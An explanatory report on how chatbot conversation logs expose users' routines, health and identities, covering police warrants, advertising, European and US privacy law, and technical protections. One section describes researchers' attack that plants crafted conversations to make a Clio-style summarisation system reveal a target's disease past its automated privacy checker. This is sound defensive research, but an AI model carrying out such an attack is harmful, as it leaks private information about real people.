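A request of this kind can affect many innocent people if the words are common. In 2023 the US Justice Department demanded that Google identify hundreds of people who had searched for the Democratic and Republican headquarters in Washington before someone planted pipe bombs there in January 2021. Google called the demand "grossly overbroad", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Secret Warrant Fight Over DOJ Pipe Bomb Probe Revealed* (2026). A similar demand to a chatbot company could cover everyone who asked for directions to a particular street.

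US courts have not settled whether police always need a warrant for chatbot conversations. The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, but under the "third-party doctrine" they can lose that protection for information they give to a company. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* calls the question open and reports on a 2026 panel whose members argued that the doctrine should not apply to chats. The government got a warrant in both the OpenAI and xAI cases, and Stanford CIS sees this as a sign of federal policy.

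### Advertising from conversations

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans. According to Christakis, personalisation is on by default, and when memory is also on, OpenAI uses past chats and stored memories to choose the advertisements. All five companies in the comparison promise in some form not to sell users' data.

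OpenAI can keep that promise and still personalise advertising because it can match advertisements to users itself. It could show a shop's advertisement for clay to someone who has mentioned a pottery class without sending the shop the conversation. The shop may still learn something when the user clicks. For example, if it asked to reach only people interested in pottery, it can infer that the visitor is probably one of them.

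Meta announced in October 2025 that from December 16 it would use conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose posts and advertisements on services such as Facebook and Instagram. In the company's example, someone who chats about hiking might see advertisements for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation for advertising. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

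Meta's list of excluded subjects doesn't include an early start or a weekly class. A platform that knows when people chat and how they feel could, in principle, show an advertisement to someone who is lonely at 2 a.m. Some participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study feared this sort of targeting and trusted advertisers less than the platform. The companies have announced that they use conversations to select advertisements, but their announcements don't show that anyone has targeted a low mood at a particular hour. No published experiment appears to have tested whether such targeting would work.

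### Documented and feared harms

| Who might use the log | Useful details | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Burglar | Address, regular absences, living alone | No known case involving chatbot logs |
| Stalker | Classes, commute, school run | No known case involving chatbot logs |
| Thief | Passwords and other credentials | Third parties used bait credentials from prompts |
| Police | Identity, plans, admissions | Warrants for ChatGPT and Grok data |
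| Advertiser | Interests, mood, time of day | Companies personalise advertisements; use of mood and hour not shown |
| Employer | Illness, job applications, late nights | Feared |
| Insurer | Medicines, sleep, drinking | Feared |

A lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, because a burglary victim would rarely find out how the burglar chose the house, and police might not think to ask about a chatbot.

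Burglars would need only a few usable logs. If one in 10,000 leaked logs gave both the user's address and a regular time they were away (an invented rate), a leak of 144,000 logs would expose about 14 homes. A program could search all the logs quickly. But the risk to the average user would be tiny, some of the details would be out of date, and a burglar might get better information by watching a street for two evenings.

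A stalker usually targets a particular person and may know them well. A former partner who still has the password can read the chats in order, without a data breach or any re-identification. The log could be unusually informative to this reader, because someone who already knows where a woman lives and works can easily interpret a passing mention of a new evening class.

An employer or insurer could harm someone even if what it inferred from the logs was wrong, and participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study did find wrong inferences. For example, an insurer that used logs to look for people who sleep badly might charge more to someone who had asked about insomnia on behalf of a parent. The customer would see only the higher price and would have no obvious reason to connect it to the chat.

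### What European law protects

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person can be identified indirectly, for instance through location data or an online identifier. A log attached to an account is therefore personal data even if no message includes a name. A company's note that the user probably works nights is also personal data, even if it is wrong.

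Special categories of personal data have stronger protection. They cover racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. A company may process such data only if an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A user's question about taking a thyroid tablet at 6 a.m. would count as health data. Daily routines are not on the list, so a remark about a 50-minute train journey to work would ordinarily get only the general protection.

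The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. Whether a log is anonymous depends on all the means that the company or someone else is reasonably likely to use to identify the person, taking into account cost, time and available technology. An unchanged log can therefore stop being anonymous as technology improves. Li's agent, for example, could search quickly and cheaply for the scientist behind an interview. A few years earlier, the same search might have taken a person hours, and a court could more easily have considered it unlikely.

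Whether logs count as personal data can also depend on who has them. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on comments that a banking authority, the Single Resolution Board, had passed to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The court held that such data isn't automatically personal data for every recipient, since that depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people. It also held that a personal opinion relates to its author, which suggests that much of what people write to a chatbot relates to them. For a provider that keeps the key linking codes to accounts, coded logs remain personal data, even if they are anonymous to a research group that receives a copy.

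In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR's definition of personal data, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The European data protection authorities objected in February 2026 that the wording would narrow the definition. The proposal has no legal effect unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

### Whether the law protects people from inferences

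In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that inferences are "economy class" personal data, which European law protects much less well than the data behind them. The law gives people rights to see, correct and delete their data, but these rights work best for facts that a person can check, such as an address. A prediction that someone is likely to fall ill is harder to correct, since there may be no right answer yet.

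Wachter and Mittelstadt also cited earlier rulings that limited what people could demand. In 2014, for example, the Court of Justice decided that applicants for Dutch residence permits could not use data protection law to obtain officials' legal analysis of their cases. The court distinguished access to personal data from access to the reasoning behind a decision.

The paper "A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposes that companies be required to justify high-risk inferences about people before using them. A company would explain why the source data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why it needs the inference, and how reliable its method is. People could then challenge the inference.

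Since then, the Court of Justice has closed part of this gap by extending the special categories to data that reveals a sensitive fact indirectly:

- In 2022 it ruled on a Lithuanian law that required some officials to publish declarations naming their partner. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, so the court treated it as sensitive.
- In 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, it held that records of visits to certain websites and apps could be sensitive too. It did not matter whether the information revealed was correct, or whether the company had been looking for it.
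- In 2024 it held that orders for non-prescription medicines sold only by pharmacies are health data, although the buyer might want them for someone else.

The 2023 ruling is the most important for chatbots because a company can't avoid the stricter rules just by showing that its inference was wrong. If a provider wrongly infers from a user's chats that she has a chronic illness, that inference could still be health data. The medicines ruling suggests that questions a user asks on behalf of a parent could also be health data.

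These rulings cover inferences about the listed subjects, so they would do little for someone whose log reveals only working hours and an empty house. Wachter and Mittelstadt also wanted companies to show in advance that their methods are reliable, which the rulings don't require.

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. An insurer that set prices automatically from chat logs might have to give a similar explanation, but a customer who doesn't know about the assessment is unlikely to ask for one.

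For trackers, the main legal question is whether users have validly agreed. IMDEA Networks, whose researchers worked with the lawyer Jorge García Herrero, reports that under the GDPR companies have no clear legal basis for sharing the conversation data and don't tell users enough about it. This is the researchers' assessment, not a court ruling. Bekos and colleagues similarly found that privacy policies described page views and clicks without saying that, on a chatbot's website, this data can contain the conversation.

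### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to doctors, health insurers and companies that handle data for them, so it usually doesn't cover what someone tells an ordinary chatbot. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that mislead consumers, for example by breaking a promise in a privacy policy.

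Some state laws go further and cover what a company infers about a person. California's privacy law explicitly includes inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics or behaviour. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see these inferences, even if the business generated them itself. A Californian could therefore ask a covered company whether it has inferred that she works nights, which an export of her chats might not show. Washington State's health privacy law, passed in 2023, covers health information that a company infers from other data, such as purchases.

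Users have also filed class-action complaints against OpenAI and Perplexity, alleging that tracking code on the two firms' websites sent information from conversations to other companies.

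## What protections remove and what they leave

Most legal rights over a log apply only once a company has it. Technical protections can change what goes into the log or who can read it. Each one usually affects only one part, such as the text, the chatbot's memory or the message times. In the three chats that suggested an empty home on Thursday evenings, removing the address would leave the pottery class in the log. Removing the message times would leave both the address and the class, because the user had typed them.

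### Removing names and addresses

Redaction removes names, places and other identifying information from a text. Pham and colleagues reproduce the instructions for the "scrubber" of OpenAnonymity, a service that forwards messages to chatbots anonymously. The scrubber uses a language model to replace names, contact details, employers, exact locations and account numbers with placeholders such as ADDRESS_1, and it uses the same placeholder each time a detail recurs. A chatbot could still write a note to a courier, and the user could fill in the address afterwards. Redaction works less well when the answer depends on the missing detail, for example when someone asks which bus stops near Elm Road.

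The scrubber's list doesn't include habits or working hours, so a mention of a class from 7 to 9 on Thursdays would probably stay in the text. After redaction, a model can also still infer details from the remaining messages, as Zaman and Garimella found for gender and country.

Language models told to leave out personal information also leave some of it in. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) told four small models to summarise 100 invented medical chats without personally identifiable information. Each model left the patient's gender in more than half of its summaries and the disease in 39 to 73 of the 100. The instructions gave names, locations and phone numbers as examples, so the models may not have classified a disease as identifying.

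### Hiding a fact or hiding an author

Rewriting goes further than redaction by changing the wording of a whole message. Dash and colleagues built Attribution Shield, a tool that predicts what ChatGPT might save from a question and suggests a less personal version. In one of their training examples, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?"

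The researchers tested two versions of the tool on about 36 real questions. One had been trained further on examples, and the other had ten examples in its instructions. GPT-4o compared each original question with its rewrite and chose the one that attributed less to the user's own actions. It chose the rewrite in 94.4% of cases for the first version and 100% for the second. The paper's statement that over 94% of rewritten questions prevent attribution is based on this test, which shows only that the rewrites attribute less than the originals. Even when rewritten, a question about quitting cannabis still suggests something about the person whose account sent it.

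To measure usefulness, Dash and colleagues had ChatGPT answer the original and rewritten questions and calculated how similar the answers were in meaning. Answers to the rewritten questions were about as close to the original response as a new answer to the original question asked without the earlier conversation. Two of the researchers also judged that the rewrites stayed useful in 87% of cases for the first version and 91% for the second. The test covered only questions that had triggered a memory on first mention, so it doesn't show how well rewriting works late in a long conversation.

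Pham and colleagues tried to hide who had written a conversation. They applied several tools to the anonymous chats in their benchmark and then repeated the matching with known accounts. A language model also rated, from 1 to 5, how much of the original requests and information survived in 1,000 conversations for each combination of tool and collection:

| Tool | What it does | Coding chats (SWE-Chat) | General chats (WildChat) |
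|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAnonymity's scrubber | Replaces identifying details and removes quirks such as emoji | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| StyleRemix | Makes the style formal and uses the active voice | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| DP-MLM | Replaces words partly at random | 1.6 | Not reported |
| PromptEmbAd | Adds a message that makes the chat look as if it has another subject | 5.0 | 5.0 |

None of the protections substantially reduced the share of users whom the program matched at least once. DP-MLM made the coding chats unintelligible, yet the program still matched about 40 to 50% of the people who wrote them. PromptEmbAd did the most to disrupt the grouping of chats by author, but a provider could look for the added message and delete it. Its perfect score also means little, because the rating model was told to ignore added messages in its judgement, whereas a real chatbot would have to read them.

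These results are compatible with those of Dash and colleagues, who tested whether a single question became less personal. A rewrite can remove the statement that someone smokes cannabis but keep the subject of the question, so the answer is still useful. But the subject also helps a program match the chat with earlier ones, especially if it is an unusual piece of software or a rare hobby.

The two studies also count success differently. Pham and colleagues count a person as re-identified after one correct match, so a tool has to protect all of that person's chats. For example, if rewriting cuts the chance of matching each chat from 5% to 2.5%, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one match for someone with 20 anonymous chats falls only from 64% to 40%.

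### Warnings before sending

A warning about private details leaves the user to decide whether to send them. University at Buffalo's *Your AI chat may reveal more than you think* (2026) reports that researchers there collected nearly 250,000 real questions to chatbots and marked more than 150,000 phrases that revealed something private, such as plans, preferences or details of work. They used this data to test small models that could run on a phone or laptop, point out the revealing words and explain the risk before the message leaves the device. Shaojie Tang, one of the researchers, said that with the right training, the small models detected such risks better than much larger cloud models.

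The university's account describes tests of detection, but not of whether people change a message after a warning. Frequent warnings might just annoy them. At the 34.5% rate in Zaman and Garimella's audit, a donor with 427 messages would see about 147 warnings. *Disclose with Care* (2026), a study of chatbots that conduct interviews, raises the opposite concern, that reminders during a conversation could make people hold back too much. It leaves this for future research to test.

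Such tools would also miss details that become sensitive only in combination, like the houseplants.

### What memory filters cost

Kaneko and colleagues tested several ways to limit what a chatbot's memory reveals about its simulated users, including two idealised filters. The direct filter discarded any user message that stated or confirmed one of the 24 attributes, and the simulated user wrote a replacement. The strict filter also discarded messages that only narrowed an attribute down. It identified these messages using the person's true profile, which no real filter could do.

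The table gives averages for two chatbot models, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4-Flash. The first column is the weighted share of attributes that the model recovered from its summaries after 80 conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 scored the replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for coherence, meaning how well they followed on from earlier conversations.

| Condition | Attributes recovered | Helpfulness | Coherence |
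|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot doesn't consult memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory without protection | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory with direct filter | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Memory with strict filter | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Software anonymises the user's messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Software anonymises the saved summaries | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Chatbot avoids mentioning attributes | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The strict filter protected users best, but with it, the replies were no better than those of a chatbot without memory. Anonymising the summaries kept most of the gain in helpfulness but lost most of the gain in coherence, because a chatbot can't follow up on details that have been removed. A provider that keeps the full log of the original conversation could still read those details.

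The last row shows the easiest protection for a provider to adopt. The researchers instructed the chatbot not to state, assume or ask the user to confirm a personal attribute unless the user raised it. This weakened the loop in which the chatbot mentions one personal detail and the user then reveals another, and it lowered coherence by only 0.3 points. But the model could still recover about half of the attributes, as it could when the chatbot didn't consult memory, so the instruction mainly prevents the extra disclosures that memory causes.

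### Deletion and temporary chats

The controls that providers offer in 2026 mostly determine what a chatbot can use later. ChatGPT keeps its saved notes when a user deletes a chat, so someone who wants to remove a detail, such as a pottery class they attend, has to check both the chat and the notes. A temporary ChatGPT chat keeps new details out of memory but can still use old ones. Google added temporary chats to Gemini in 2025.

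Deletion works well against a person who gets into the account afterwards, such as a former partner with the password. It can't remove a title that a tracker has already collected or a copy that a researcher has received. A court can also delay deletion, as in the copyright case against OpenAI.

### Rounding the times and shortening the log

A provider could also store less exact times. Suppose an invented user starts several chats a day and asks about glazes every Thursday evening after a pottery class. The table shows one of these chats at different levels of precision:

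| Precision | Stored time | Sleep estimate | Thursday habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute | Thursday, October 1, 9:24 p.m. | Possible | Visible |
| Day | Thursday, October 1 | Not possible from times | Visible |
| Week | Week of September 28 | Not possible from times | Not visible from times |

If a log keeps only the date of each chat, an analyst can't tell when the first and last chats of the day took place, and so can't identify the person's quiet hours. The questions about glazes still appear every Thursday. If the provider records dates in universal time, a New Yorker's chat at 9:24 p.m. on Thursday is dated Friday, but the weekly pattern remains.

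Rounding timestamps to the nearest hour would protect users very little, because it moves each one by only 15 minutes on average, much less than the usual error in a sleep estimate for a single night. If timestamps were rounded to the day, users could no longer search for what they asked that morning, and researchers would lose the daily peaks in use. Neither kind of rounding affects a message in which the user mentions getting up at 6.

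Keeping logs for a shorter time has almost the opposite effect. Four weeks include about 20 workdays, enough to estimate when a user sleeps from the average times of the first and last chats, but only four Thursdays. Suppose again that a user has a 30% chance of starting a chat in each of 35 evening hours a week. After four weeks, about eight of those hours would be empty by chance, compared with two after eight weeks. About a quarter of four-week logs would also show a chat in the same hour every week by chance. The times alone would therefore be poor evidence of a weekly class, although one message about the class would be enough to reveal it.

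Short retention does little to hide a user's gender or country, since a few conversations can be enough to infer them. A provider with a one-month limit also still keeps recent chats, which are the most useful for matching anonymous conversations to accounts. The limit helps more if the user stopped using the named account more than a month ago, because the provider has already deleted the chats it would need for comparison.

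### Hiding the sender or the content

An anonymising proxy forwards messages without the sender's details. If it sends the chats about houseplants, pottery and the parcel separately, nothing outside the text shows the provider that one person wrote all three. The provider can still read the chats and try to match them to an author.

Pham and colleagues compare proxy services to a VPN, which hides a person's internet address from websites. Proxies work with most chatbots and can support features such as web search. But users have to trust the company that runs the proxy, since they have no formal proof that it doesn't keep or sell their messages. The chatbot provider also can't offer ordinary account-based memory to someone it doesn't recognise.

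Running the chatbot on the user's own device keeps the user's identity and messages from the provider. The log may still exist on the phone or laptop, where a thief or a partner could find it. A phone can run only fairly small models, and any feature that searches the web or reads an online calendar sends some information off the device.

As a compromise, a large model can run in a data centre inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the computer designed to keep even the operator from reading messages. Apple, Google and Meta have introduced such services. The operator may still see when a device connects, and if it can recognise the device each time, it could use those times to estimate when the user sleeps.

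Two cryptographic methods can hide the content without relying on protected hardware. With homomorphic encryption, a computer calculates on encrypted data without decrypting it. Secure multiparty computation splits the work among several computers so that none of them has the whole message. According to Pham and colleagues, these methods either require too much computation for normal use or, like protected hardware, are limited to certain models or providers.

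### Publishing only grouped results

Providers can also keep the full logs and publish only summaries of many conversations, as Microsoft did for Copilot. A reader may learn that questions about sleep are more common at night, but not who asked them. The provider can still study each person's log.

Clio, Anthropic's system for analysing chats while protecting privacy, uses a language model to summarise each chat, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries and discards small groups. Another model describes each remaining group, and a third checks the descriptions for private information. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* adds that each published finding must represent a sufficiently diverse set of users. *Clio* (2024) reports an audit of 5,000 conversations that found no groups containing private data.

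Annamalai and colleagues tested a harder case, in which an outsider adds conversations designed to make the system reveal someone else's. They ran their own copy of Clio on real WildChat conversations and invented medical chats, with the medical chats as targets. The outsider already knew a patient's age, gender and at least one symptom, and tried to learn the patient's disease from the published summaries.

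This worked for a substantial share of the targets in small collections, and when the program gave an answer, it was almost always right. It worked for far fewer targets in a collection of 100,000 chats. The automated checker flagged none of the summaries that had revealed a disease. Its explanations were often that the summaries contained no names and that age and gender were common information, but the combination was enough to identify the target.

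Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how feasible the attack was. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*, in 2026 the company let three outside institutions study Claude use through the same system, now called Anthropic Insights, and commissioned another privacy audit. The auditors couldn't re-identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider outsiders who plant conversations, and that publishing more summaries gives them more reason to try.

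They also argue that the systems of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have similar weaknesses, but they didn't test those systems. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use sorted messages into fixed categories and published only results that covered at least 100 users. Fixed categories are much less likely to include a stray personal detail than a freely written summary is.

### Limiting what one conversation can change

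Differential privacy replaces these layers of filters with a mathematical limit. Suppose a provider publishes the exact number of people in a small town who chat between 3 and 4 a.m., and the number rises from 41 to 42 in the week a nurse opens an account. Someone who knows when she joined, and that nobody else's habits changed, can tell she was awake then. A differentially private system adds random noise to the number before publishing it, so 41 and 42 could easily produce the same figure.

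A value called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. In the strictest form, adding or removing one protected contribution can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.04 when ε = 0.04. A standard way to protect a single count is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε, here 25 people. That would make the count of 42 useless but would hardly affect a count of 42,000.

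*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to summaries of chatbot conversations. The system groups the conversations with added noise and publishes noisy counts of keywords for each group. A language model then writes the summaries from those keywords, without reading the conversations.

*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images. The combined ε for all the published statistics was at most 0.04. The researchers could describe how people used the tool, but the noise added to protect privacy prevented precise comparisons of the length and wording of requests. They also left out groups with fewer than 50 conversations, so unusual uses do not appear in the results.

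Their guarantee protects one conversation, not one person. If someone contributed several, the limit multiplies with each:

| Conversations from one person | Largest possible change in the probability of a result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 times |
| 10 | 1.5 times |
| 50 | 7.4 times |
| 100 | 55 times |

These are worst cases rather than estimates of what leaked, and few people would have 100 such conversations in the study's 90 days. But a routine consists of repeated behaviour, so the guarantee is weakest for the heavy users whose logs reveal the most about their days.

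Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on Urania, with ε set to 25 and 50. Even at 25, the formal limit is a factor of about 72 billion, which is practically no guarantee. The noise still made the attack's answers much less reliable at 25, but at 50 they were always right for one family of models. Kairouz helped develop both Urania and the attack, so an independent test would be useful.

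Researchers disagree somewhat about how much less useful differential privacy makes the system. Annamalai and colleagues point to a substantial loss, for example in the range of topics it covers, while Tucker-Ray and colleagues report that evaluators preferred its summaries to those of a system without differential privacy.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) proposes protecting the whole person instead. Its system combines everything a user contributed and caps the total before adding noise. Someone with 100 conversations about night shifts can't influence the results beyond the cap, but the published statistics also reflect less of what the heaviest users do.
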